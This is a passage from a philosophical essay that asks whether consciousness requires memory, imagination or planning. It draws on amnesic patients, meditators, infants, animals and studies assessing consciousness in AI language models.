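The fourth step is convincing, because nobody can work out what will happen if she leaves the umbrella at home using a model that doesn't extend beyond the front door. The last step is much weaker. Friston says only that it "now seems more plausible" to call such creatures conscious, and he relies heavily on the contrast with viruses. But a vegan also has a brain, several senses and a memory, and any of these might explain the difference. It would be better to compare two animals that differ only in whether they can model the consequences of their actions.

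Friston also points out that people in a coma or under anaesthesia show only reflexes, which deal with the here and now. But a person who doesn't respond may be dreaming, and many people woken from anaesthesia have said they were. He adds that researchers often look for consciousness in barely responsive patients by asking them to imagine something, such as playing tennis. This test can only find conscious patients who are able to imagine, so its results can't show that consciousness requires imagination.

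Friston's remaining argument concerns the "hard problem", the question of why brain activity comes with any experience. He thinks a non-conscious version of himself couldn't raise this problem, because raising it takes "what if" thoughts. That may be so, but someone who lost the ability to raise it could still feel pain.

### From self-consciousness to consciousness

In his article, Friston argues that consciousness requires self-consciousness. At the crucial point, he says that a creature is self-conscious if and only if it models the consequences of its actions, and in the next sentence he concludes that viruses aren't conscious. This follows only if nothing can be conscious without being self-conscious, which is what he set out to show. After that he often writes "(self) consciousness", which makes the gap easy to miss.

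Without that premise, the argument supports the weaker conclusion that a creature must be able to model the consequences of its actions to be aware of itself as the author of its actions. This is quite plausible, but a dog with a thorn in its paw might feel pain without being aware of itself as the author of anything.

Friston also uses both terms in varying ways. He later says that self-consciousness requires a model that distinguishes oneself from others, which is more demanding than knowing that one is about to pick up an umbrella. His glossary defines consciousness as the process of approximate inference, which would make a virus conscious after all. He calls his answer polemical and says it remains to be seen whether his distinction is useful.

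*‘Seeing the Dark’* (2018) links how conscious a process is to how far its plans extend in time. This is hard to believe of feelings, because a woman planning her pension thirty years ahead doesn't seem to feel a burnt finger more strongly than a child who is thinking about lunch. *Consciousness in active inference* (2021) includes much shorter periods. On that account, consciousness arises in a system that evaluates how well outcomes match its expectations, which can be anything from adjusting a single movement to judging how much control it has in general. *The Self-Simulational Theory of temporal extension* (2023) suggests that the present seems to last because the brain compares the body as it is with simulations of what the body might do, and people experience the difference as a stretch of time.

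The review *Embodied Neuropsychodynamics of the Relational Self Across Space and Time* (2026) adds that people often simulate possible futures through bodily sensations and imagined movements. Like Friston, it argues that self-consciousness depends on models that anticipate the consequences of action, and concludes that conscious experience is "therefore" temporally thick. This conclusion still needs an argument that all experience involves self-consciousness.

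### Errands and card games

If consciousness required good planning, people who plan badly because of brain damage should be less conscious than others, or not conscious at all. In 1991 the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal lobe damage who did well on intelligence tests but had great trouble organising their days. The researchers sent them to a shopping street with eight simple tasks, such as buying a loaf of bread, and a few rules, such as spending as little as possible. The patients worked less efficiently than healthy people, broke more rules and left more tasks undone.

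These patients could clearly see the bread, since they could walk into a shop, ask for something and talk about what they were doing. So people can have experiences without being able to organise a morning's errands. But a patient who goes into a bakery because he wants bread is still acting towards a goal, and he could probably compare two loaves. He has lost the ability to coordinate many goals at once, which is a more demanding ability than Friston's argument requires.

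Another group of patients has trouble with a simpler kind of foresight. In the Iowa Gambling Test, people draw cards from several decks and try to learn which decks pay best in the long run. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes tended to choose decks with large wins and high risks. It suggests that they respond impulsively to recent rewards without reflecting on their overall strategy. These patients can still see the cards and hear the experimenter.

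A low score on this test doesn't always mean that someone can't plan. Patients with hippocampal damage also failed to learn which decks were best, even when there was no delay between cards. But they didn't favour any deck, risky or not, and their skin reacted both before and after they drew a card, whereas the frontal patients' skin hardly reacted at all. The hippocampal patients seem to have failed because they couldn't learn the details of the task.

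### K.C. and next year's money

Tulving's amnesic patient K.C. could hardly imagine himself in the future. When Tulving asked what he would be doing tomorrow, he paused for 15 seconds and said he didn't know. He described his mind as "blank" and compared the experience to swimming in the middle of a lake with nothing to hold him up.

*Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) shows that K.C. understood time well, although some researchers concluded that people like him are trapped in the present. He said that nobody can change the past, but people can change the future "by doing different things". He could put 10 of 15 events from his own life in the right order, and four of the five he misplaced were events he didn't know about. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the lowest 1% for living for present pleasure.

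K.C. might have learned to talk about the future without caring about it. In *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel* (2011), Kwan, Craver and colleagues tested whether the future affected his choices by measuring how much he discounted later rewards. If a woman would be equally happy with $60 today or $100 in a year, the wait has reduced the value of the $100 to her by 40%. K.C. considered rewards of $100 and $2,000, with delays of up to ten years. His choices were within the range of healthy people's. He didn't discount later rewards much more steeply than other people, as he should have if only the present mattered to him, or always choose the larger sum, as he should have if delays meant nothing to him. In a later paper, *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues say that people with amnesia don't discount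 abnormally steeply.

K.C.'s choices also fitted the idea that people try to avoid regret. Many people would rather have $3,000 for certain than an 80% chance of $4,000. Yet when both chances are divided by four, they prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. One explanation is that they expect to regret turning down a sure thing and getting nothing. In *An Allais paradox without mental time travel*, Craver, Cova and colleagues tested whether this pattern depends on imagining one's own future. K.C. showed the pattern as much as healthy people did, though he couldn't think of any regrets of his own.

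The choices involved imaginary money, and K.C. may not have thought about the consequences in detail. He said he went by a gut feeling, and supposed he would put the money in the bank. He may have relied on a general rule that sooner is better unless the later sum is much larger. If so, he still took the future into account without imagining himself in it.

Imagining the future can affect a choice. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes an experiment in which researchers prompted people to imagine spending a future reward. Healthy people became more willing to wait for it, but amnesic patients did not. Losing the ability to imagine oneself in the past or future may also change what a person thinks about. Servais and colleagues note that patients with hippocampal damage tend to think more about the present, whereas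 healthy people think more about the past or future.

K.C. is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that consciousness requires projecting oneself into a personal future. He was awake, answered questions and could report that nothing came to mind. But he is a poor test of the lower grades because, according to *Memory as Social Glue*, his working memory and executive function (the abilities people use to control and organise what they do) were intact.

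*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, by contrast, argues that amnesic patients have lost "temporal consciousness" unless they confabulate, which means sincerely reporting false memories. It counts planning and imagining the future as aspects of temporal consciousness. But it rejects the idea that people predict the future by remembering the past, since nobody needs to remember drinking tea this morning to predict eating sushi for dinner.

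If temporal consciousness means only the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future, K.C. had lost it. Craver and colleagues warn that the phrase is prone to "semantic drift", in which a writer defines it narrowly, shows that K.C. lacks it, and then says that he has no sense of time. It would be an even larger mistake to conclude that he had less experience of the room he was sitting in.

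### Meditators who aren't planning anything

Someone absorbed in music or a film is a counterexample only to the claim that consciousness requires active planning. Friston's view seems close to that claim, because he suggests that the thickness of a person's model grows and shrinks as she wakes and sleeps, so what her brain is doing now matters on his view.

Experiences with very little content are a harder test. *Nondual Awareness and Minimal Phenomenal Experience* says they can occur during meditation, on the edge of sleep, on waking from anaesthesia and during sensory deprivation. People sometimes report that their sense of time, body or self has faded or gone. The paper adds that some of these episodes may be blackouts, with no experience.

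In *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, Gamma and Metzinger (2021) asked meditators about "pure awareness", in which a person is aware of being aware and perhaps of nothing else. They received 3,627 responses, 1,403 of them usable. Each participant chose one such experience and answered 92 questions about it, mostly by moving a slider between 0 and 100. One question asked whether they had been planning or thinking about the future. Two others asked whether they knew they could control their attention, or think deliberately, if they wanted to.

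The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. In the table, a number near 1 means that a question is closely tied to a group, and a number near 0 means that the two have little to do with each other.

| Question | Tie to "Thoughts and Feelings" | Tie to "Mental Agency" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Were you planning or thinking about the future? | 0.35 | 0.04 |
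| Did you know you could control your attention if you wanted to? | −0.05 | 0.81 |
| Did you know you could deliberately think thoughts if you wanted to? | −0.05 | 0.78 |

The two groups were only weakly correlated (0.20), so participants seem to have treated doing something mentally and being able to do it as different things. For example, someone could be planning nothing and still know that she was able to plan.

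The survey doesn't establish that anyone stopped planning completely. Gamma and Metzinger allowed participants to choose experiences that included thoughts and perceptions, and they point out that even experienced meditators often lose their concentration. Their stronger working hypothesis is that there is a form of experience without any sense of time, agency or first-person perspective. If a person can be wide awake in such a state, she can be conscious without experiencing herself as someone about to act.

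### Can the meditators be trusted?

These reports may be unreliable for several reasons. The survey included two almost identical questions about whether the experience had a non-visual "radiance", and only about half of the participants gave both questions answers within 10 points of each other. Some participants were describing experiences from many years earlier. Many had probably read that planning and the sense of self disappear in deep meditation, which could have affected what they noticed or remembered. People who found the questions hard to answer may have given up on the survey.

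Memory is the most serious difficulty. Gamma and Metzinger define a "full-absorption episode" as one in which the person can later report only pure awareness. But she might have wondered briefly about dinner and then forgotten doing so. They also think someone in this state wouldn't be trying to memorise it. So her report is good evidence that planning wasn't prominent, but much weaker evidence that there was none.

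Friston could add that the meditator's brain kept modelling the future without her noticing. That may be true, but it would make his theory compatible with almost anything a meditator says. He would then need evidence from the brain that this modelling continues during full absorption, and that experience stops when the modelling stops.

Even an accurate report from a meditator of an experience without planning wouldn't refute the claim that consciousness requires the capacity to plan. After meditating, she gets up and makes lunch. Perhaps she couldn't have planned lunch until the absorption passed, but a sleeping lifeguard also can't swim until she wakes up, and we still say she is able to swim.

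### When every expectation counts as a plan

Someone could reply that the meditator and the music lover never stop planning, because even simple perception prepares for action. When a woman looks at a cup, her brain may already be preparing her hand to grasp it and predicting what she will see when her eyes move. The music lover expects another note. If such preparation and prediction count as planning, perhaps every experience involves planning.

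Brains may well work like this, but by this standard K.C. was planning all the time, and so is any animal that adjusts its movements to what it senses. Even defenders of temporal thickness require more than this. *‘Seeing the Dark’* links the degree of consciousness to active planning and explicitly not to the depth of perceptual inference. Friston says that researchers can use the same principles of prediction to explain vision and to simulate how single cells form patterns, and that this needn't involve consciousness. If such expectations counted as planning, the requirement would exclude few creatures that anyone thinks are conscious.

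Goal-directed action is a more interesting requirement, because some creatures might have sensory expectations without ever acting to achieve a result. None of the patients described above had lost this ability. A conscious person who had lost it would be hard to recognise as conscious, because answering a question and squeezing a hand to signal pain are both goal-directed actions.

Ordinary pain gives a little evidence against the view that consciousness requires planning. A man who touches a hot pan pulls his hand away by reflex, then seems to feel the burn before he forms any plan, such as holding his hand under the cold tap. Perhaps he can feel pain only because he is able to plan, but that would need a separate argument.

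## Infants, animals and machines

A newborn baby can't tell anyone whether a pinprick hurts, and a chatbot's remarks about its feelings depend on how engineers trained it. Researchers need indirect evidence to judge whether either is conscious. They could test for each capacity on a list like McKenzie's and deny consciousness to anything that lacks any of them. Or they could treat memory, imagination and planning as markers, as Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka treat unlimited associative learning. Finding a marker makes consciousness more probable, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out.

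### What a missing marker shows

Suppose an island has 100 kinds of animal. Fifty are conscious and fifty aren't, but nobody knows which are which. Ten of the conscious kinds can plan, and so can one of the kinds that aren't conscious. A biologist picks a kind at random and tests whether it can plan. If it can, the probability that it is conscious rises from 50% to 91%, because 10 of the 11 kinds that plan are conscious. If it can't, the probability falls only to 45%, because 40 of the 89 kinds that don't plan are conscious.

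The result is very different if consciousness requires planning.

| | Planning is only a marker | Consciousness requires planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conscious kinds that can plan | 10 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Other kinds that can plan | 1 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Probability of consciousness in a kind that can plan | 91% | 98% |
| Probability of consciousness in a kind that can't | 45% | 0% |

The two readings nearly agree about animals that plan, so studying clever animals won't do much to show which reading is right.

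The inability to plan is only weak evidence against consciousness here, because most of the conscious kinds can't plan. With other markers, absence is stronger evidence than presence. Suppose 49 of the 50 conscious kinds pull away from things that injure them, and so do 40 of the 50 kinds that aren't conscious. Seeing an animal pull away raises the probability that it is conscious only from 50% to 55%, but if it never pulls away, the probability falls to 9%.

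Nobody knows how many conscious animals can plan, and the two sides disagree about this. A biologist who is unsure which side is right can combine the two columns. If she thinks there is a one in four chance that consciousness requires planning, a failed planning test should lower her probability that the animal is conscious from 50% to 38%.

### Newborn babies

If consciousness requires demanding mental abilities, babies probably become conscious late. *Consciousness in the cradle* (2023), by Tim Bayne and colleagues, describes "late-onset" views, on which the necessary abilities are unlikely to appear before a child's first birthday. On "early-onset" views, babies are probably conscious at birth or soon after, and perhaps in the last three months of pregnancy. According to Trinity College Dublin's *New research sheds fresh light on mystery of infant consciousness* (2023), Bayne and colleagues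 found evidence of some form of experience by birth. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that they think a baby is aware of fewer things at once than an adult and takes longer to grasp what is in front of her.

Medical Xpress also reports a suggestion that newborns can plan their responses to other people. If so, they may meet a weak requirement for planning, but preparing a response to a face is much simpler than comparing a bus trip with a train trip.

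Memory in infants is also a matter of degree. In 2025 Tristan Yates and colleagues scanned the brains of 26 babies and toddlers, aged 4 to 25 months, while showing them pictures. If a child's hippocampus had been more active when she first saw a picture, she tended to look at it longer when it reappeared beside a new one. The effect was clearer in children over a year old. Younger babies also learn associations, but *Learning to remember* considers the possibility that they do so without relying on the hippocampus.

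Suppose that consciousness requires a hippocampus that can store particular events, and that a baby's hippocampus starts doing this at ten months. Then she would feel nothing when a nurse pricked her heel at nine months but would feel pain at eleven months, although she cried and pulled away in much the same way both times. McKenzie reaches a similar conclusion about foetuses. If memory is only a marker of consciousness, Yates's study slightly strengthens the already strong case that one-year-olds are conscious, and a younger baby's poor memory does little to weaken the case that she is conscious too.

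Brain scans provide another marker. *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness* found that newborns already have key features of the networks that combine information from different senses and higher brain functions. It distinguishes "core awareness" of the present moment from the "extended awareness" that memories of one's own life make possible. The brain networks change a great deal before adulthood, so finding an early version of them in newborns is only moderate evidence of core awareness.

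*A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) reports the opinions of people attending two conferences. Of the 247 who answered, 75% thought that newborns are typically conscious, 9% thought they aren't, and the rest were undecided. 87% credited newborns with sensory experience, but only 24% credited them with cognitive experience. About 60% chose behaviour as a guide to infant consciousness, about as many chose brain markers, and 30% chose theories (people could choose more than one).

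So most of these people seem to think that babies can see and feel without having experiences of thinking. But the survey only measures opinion, and most of the people at the conferences didn't answer it. Some answers are also hard to interpret. Although 215 people said newborns have sensory experience, only 186 had said newborns are conscious. Perhaps the others meant that newborns would have sensory experience if they were conscious at all.

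### Children without most of their cortex

In 2007 the neuroscientist Björn Merker described children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid fills most of the space that the cerebral hemispheres normally occupy. He had spent a week with several of these children and their families. The children were often alert. They smiled and laughed at some things, cried or arched their backs at others, and responded differently to familiar people. Some kicked at hanging toys to make noise. Merker argued that the upper brainstem, which these children still have, can support a basic form of consciousness.

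These children very probably can't imagine next weekend or choose between two plans for it. If consciousness requires these abilities, a child who laughs when she hears her mother's voice isn't enjoying anything. If they are only markers of it, her laughter makes it more likely that she is enjoying the voice, and her inability to plan makes it only slightly less likely.

Her laughter isn't conclusive, though. Nervous systems can do surprising things without the cortex, as when rats with severed spinal cords learned to avoid shocks to their legs. Many researchers also think experience depends on the cortex. When Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers asked about the main neural basis of infant consciousness, 42% chose sensory cortex and 28% chose systems below the cortex. Someone who thinks sensory cortex is essential has a serious reason to doubt that the laughing child feels anything, but that reason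 doesn't involve planning. These children also often have some cortex left, so even if they are conscious, they may not show that people can be conscious without a cortex.

### Jays, ravens and rats

Scrub-jays hide food and come back for it later. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues taught some jays that they would spend the morning in one of two rooms, only one of which had breakfast. When the birds unexpectedly had a chance to store pine nuts one evening, they put more in the room without breakfast.

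Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) cite this study in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* as evidence that jays plan. They also cite a study in which ravens seemed to plan when researchers offered them tools or tokens they would need later. They don't think learning from past rewards can fully explain this kind of behaviour, though they mention critics of both studies.

Even if the jay is planning, it may not be consciously imagining a hungry morning. Birch and colleagues suggest a way to look for conscious imagining in animals. People take about as long to imagine walking across a room as they do to walk across it. If an animal's mental rehearsal of an action also took about as long as the action, that would be some evidence that it was imagining the action as people do.

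Rats provide another kind of evidence. In one experiment, they could get a sugary drink only by entering a cold chamber, and they put up with lower temperatures for sweeter drinks. So they seem to weigh how good the drink is against how bad the cold is. Iguanas and hermit crabs make similar trade-offs. Birch and colleagues note that combining information from different senses, as the rats had to do, may be possible without consciousness.

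Rats also keep some record of their past. Madan discusses evidence that cells in an animal's hippocampus replay earlier sequences of activity. If a rat hears a sound while learning something, playing the sound again during deep sleep can reactivate what it learned. This replay could be a kind of mental time travel, but it could also happen without any conscious experience.

Suppose that rats have no foresight. If consciousness requires foresight, then a rat that hesitates at the entrance to the cold chamber doesn't feel cold. If foresight is only a marker of consciousness, the rat's trade-off between sugar and cold is still evidence that it feels cold, and its lack of foresight weakens that evidence only slightly.

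### Kanzi's imaginary juice

Kanzi was a bonobo who lived at a research centre in Iowa until he died in 2025, and who communicated with people by pointing to symbols. Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, tested whether he could keep track of things that weren't there.

An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, pretended to pour one cup back into the jug, and then asked Kanzi, a bonobo, where the juice was. Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* reports that 68% of the time he chose the cup that should still have juice, although nobody rewarded him or told him whether he was right. He did about as well with a pretend grape (68.9%).

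Kanzi might have believed that the cup had real juice in it. To check this, the researchers offered him a cup of real juice and an empty cup that they had pretended to pour juice into. He chose the real juice 77.8% of the time, so he could usually tell the difference.

In Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?*, the biologist Daniel Povinelli suggests a simpler explanation, that Kanzi may have noticed which cup the experimenter hadn't touched. The test with real juice doesn't obviously rule this out, because Kanzi could have chosen real juice by sight and picked the untouched cup when both were empty. The psychologist Paul Harris points out in Live Science that two-year-olds invent their own pretend games, which Kanzi didn't do in these experiments. Kanzi was also only one animal, with an unusual upbringing.

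If Bastos and Krupenye are right, at least one ape, Kanzi, could represent something that wasn't the case. The experiment is much more informative about imagination than about whether he was conscious. If he had pointed to the cups at random, anyone who thought that the test was a good one and that consciousness required this kind of imagination should have concluded that he couldn't feel toothache, but few people would have concluded that.

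### The form of experience and its presence

Birch and colleagues propose five dimensions of animal consciousness, and an animal could be high on one and low on another. They don't think it makes sense to rank animals on a single scale from less to more conscious.

| Dimension | What varies | One way to study it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceptual richness | How much detail an animal experiences through each sense | Train it to distinguish very similar things |
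| Evaluative richness | How finely its experiences vary in how good or bad they feel | Offer it sweeter drinks in colder places |
| Unity | Whether its experiences at one time belong to a single point of view | Train it with one eye covered and test it with the other |
| Temporality | How far its experience connects different times | Test whether it plans, or remembers what happened where and when |
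| Selfhood | How far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world | See whether it notices in a mirror that it has a mark on its body |

Memory and foresight both belong to temporality. So a creature with little of either may still have experiences, though brief and disconnected ones. Birch and colleagues say we can even conceive of an animal that has such fragmented experiences and is aware of itself as having them.

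*Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework* describes the five dimensions as ways consciousness may vary among conscious beings. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* applies them to crows, jays and their relatives, and concludes that these birds stand out for temporal richness, even compared with humans. It considers what the birds' experience may be like if they are conscious, but doesn't try to show that they are.

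The framework therefore shows how memory and foresight could matter a great deal without being required for consciousness, but it doesn't show that they aren't required. Someone could accept all five dimensions and still hold that nothing with zero temporality is conscious. That view is quite plausible if temporality includes retention, but much less plausible if it means planning where to store nuts. Some dimensions may also be more necessary than others, since it is hard to see what an animal with no perceptual or evaluative experience could be experiencing.

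### Two problems with markers

Researchers developed most theories of consciousness by studying adult humans, so it is unclear how closely an animal or machine has to resemble us to count as conscious. The philosopher Henry Shevlin calls this the specificity problem. Suppose a theory links consciousness to working memory. Most people can keep about four things in mind, a honey bee might keep two for a few seconds, and a calculator stores one number until somebody presses a button. If the theory requires a working memory like ours, it probably excludes the bee, but if any temporary store is enough, it includes the calculator.

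This affects both approaches, but it is worse for strict requirements because they need a precise boundary. Someone who uses markers can treat a bee's memory as weaker evidence than a jay's. *All animals are conscious in their own way* describes a framework by Dung and Newen that partly provides for such grading, with ten dimensions and a distinction between strong and weak indicators. Weak indicators suggest consciousness only if an animal has several of them, or one to a high degree. But researchers still have to decide how much each indicator should count, and people may misjudge this. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* argues that ordinary people systematically give some cues too much weight when judging whether an animal is conscious.

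The philosopher Kristin Andrews objects to using lists of markers to decide which animals are conscious. She argues that researchers should instead adopt the working assumption that all animals are conscious and study how their experiences differ. She thinks that a good theory of consciousness may have to come from studying very simple animals, and that researchers are unlikely to study the experience of worms if they first have to prove that worms have any.

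Andrews is right that nobody has independently checked the markers. We stipulated that ten of the island's fifty conscious kinds could plan, but no real biologist can count the conscious kinds. Her assumption may well lead to useful research, but assuming that worms are conscious isn't evidence that they are, so it doesn't help a government decide whether to protect them. It also doesn't help with machines, because it covers only animals.

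### Looking for consciousness in machines

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't dethrone consciousness!*, Hoel writes that his newborn daughter "will do nothing much, functionally, for months to come". He thinks she is conscious and that language models aren't. Yet a language model would easily outscore her on tests of memory, imagination and planning. So people who agree with Hoel about both can't be judging consciousness by those capacities alone.

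In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues set out a method for assessing AI systems for consciousness, and they published a revised version in 2025. They work out which features each scientific theory of consciousness would lead us to look for in a machine, then check for those features. According to global workspace theory, for example, a state becomes conscious when the brain makes its content available to many specialised systems at once, so researchers would look for a similar arrangement in the machine. A system with more of these features is a better candidate for consciousness, but no single feature settles the question.

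In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) calculate the probability that a system is conscious. They use 13 perspectives on consciousness and 206 indicators, which bear on 20 broader features such as learning, goal-directed agency and the ability to combine information from different times. They surveyed experts about language models and chickens, and supplied their own answers for humans and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Every system starts with a one in six probability of being conscious.

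| System | Final probability | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 85% | 28 to 1 in favour |
| Chickens | 49% | 4.6 to 1 in favour |
| Language models of 2024 | 8% | 2.3 to 1 against |
| ELIZA | 0.6% | 20 to 1 against |

Shiller and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that the language models have an 8% chance of being conscious, because that figure depends heavily on the starting probability of one in six. They are more confident in the ranking of the systems and the direction of the evidence. (Humans score only 85% partly because their model leaves out our introspective evidence that we are conscious.) The study also covers only older language models, not the later "reasoning" models.

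The model treats the absence of a feature much as the island example does. If a feature is very rare among non-conscious systems and only weakly associated with consciousness, finding it multiplies the odds of consciousness by 9.8, while not finding it multiplies them by 0.8. If most non-conscious systems also have the feature, finding it can multiply the odds by 1.1 and not finding it by 0.14.

Scores differ sharply across the 13 perspectives. Language models score 57% on a perspective that emphasises the complexity of a system's thinking, but 2% on one that emphasises similarity to living things. Chickens score higher than language models on 11 of the 13.

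The model treats indicators as separate pieces of evidence, but several may have the same cause. Shiller and colleagues illustrate this problem with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the paper to check it. The problem is particularly relevant to memory, imagination and planning. If one mechanism enables a machine to do all three, as in the robot memory that Balkenius and colleagues built, finding all three abilities may provide little more evidence than finding one.

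### Machines that engineers trained to plan

On the island, only one of the fifty non-conscious kinds could plan. The proportion is probably much higher among non-conscious machines, because engineers build many machines to plan. Suppose 50 machines are conscious and 50 aren't, and all of the conscious ones and 45 of the others can plan. Finding that a machine can plan then raises the probability that it is conscious only from 50% to 53%.

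Khadangi's point about descriptions of feelings also applies to descriptions of memories and plans, since language models learn to produce all of these from human writing. Shiller and colleagues call this kind of difficulty the "gaming problem". It also affects denials, because a company could train a model to deny having feelings.

Natural selection favours animals that plan, whether or not they are conscious, which somewhat weakens planning as evidence of consciousness in jays too. But jays didn't learn to plan by copying descriptions of human planning, and they share ancestors with us, so the mechanisms behind their planning are more likely to resemble ours than a machine's are.

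Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude to count to five while it "introspected deeply". As Claude counted, words that never appeared in its answer became active inside it, including "half way" and, after five, "done". The researchers think this hidden activity works somewhat like a global workspace, because it makes information available to the rest of the network.

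This is better evidence about how the model works than anything it could write about itself, because it doesn't depend on the model's own description. It suggests that the model keeps track of where it is in a task, which is a simple kind of working memory. But Anthropic says the experiments don't show that Claude can have experiences, and connects the results with access consciousness. "Consciousness" was also among the hidden words, which isn't surprising because the model had just been told to introspect.

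A requirement for consciousness can wrongly exclude animals or wrongly include machines. Evers, Farisco and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness*, warn that if we reduce experience to access, and limit access to higher cognitive functions, we may exclude simpler animals without examining them. They add that requiring reports of experience can produce wrong answers about machines, which are increasingly good at imitating human communication. Their own minimal condition for awareness is the intentional use of information to achieve goals. A chess program uses information to win, so it may seem to meet this condition. Evers and colleagues could reply that the program doesn't do this *intentionally*, but they would then need to explain what that means without assuming that only conscious systems have intentions.

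### The cost of being wrong

If people wrongly deny that something is conscious, they may cause suffering without knowing it. As late as the 1980s, surgeons operated on some newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors doubted that newborns felt pain. Mint notes that welfare laws long excluded some animals, such as lobsters and crabs. With machines, the number of victims could be enormous, since a single instruction might create a great many copies.

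Wrongly attributing consciousness can also do harm. Shiller and colleagues point out that people might give consideration to machines that don't matter and so neglect humans and other animals that do. For example, a hospital might keep a patient waiting for a computer because the program running on it seemed afraid of being switched off. If the program felt nothing, the patient would suffer without sparing the program any suffering.

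Whether it is worse to wrongly attribute consciousness or to wrongly deny it depends on the case. Giving a baby pain relief she doesn't need usually does little harm, but she may suffer terribly if she needs it and doesn't get it, so even a fairly low probability that she feels pain would be enough to justify treatment. A strict requirement for memory or planning is a bad guide here because it assigns no chance of feeling pain to a baby who fails the test. If people also treat imagination, memory and planning as sufficient for consciousness, they might wrongly attribute it to a machine that passes every test but feels nothing.

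Some philosophers think planning could matter morally even without consciousness. In their 2024 report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues discuss "robust agency" as a separate possible basis for moral concern. A machine might have long-term goals, make plans to achieve them, and change its plans when they fail. If it can have real desires without feeling anything, perhaps we harm it by frustrating those desires.

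Many people will doubt this, because it is hard to see why frustrating a machine's desire would be bad for it if nothing feels good or bad to it. Defenders can reply that some harms to people don't depend on feelings either. A man whose business partner secretly ruins his life's work seems worse off even if he never finds out. But that man is conscious and had feelings about his work, so his case doesn't show that a machine with no feelings could be harmed. If the defenders are right, a machine's ability to plan would be a reason to consider its interests, even though that ability is weak evidence that the machine is conscious.
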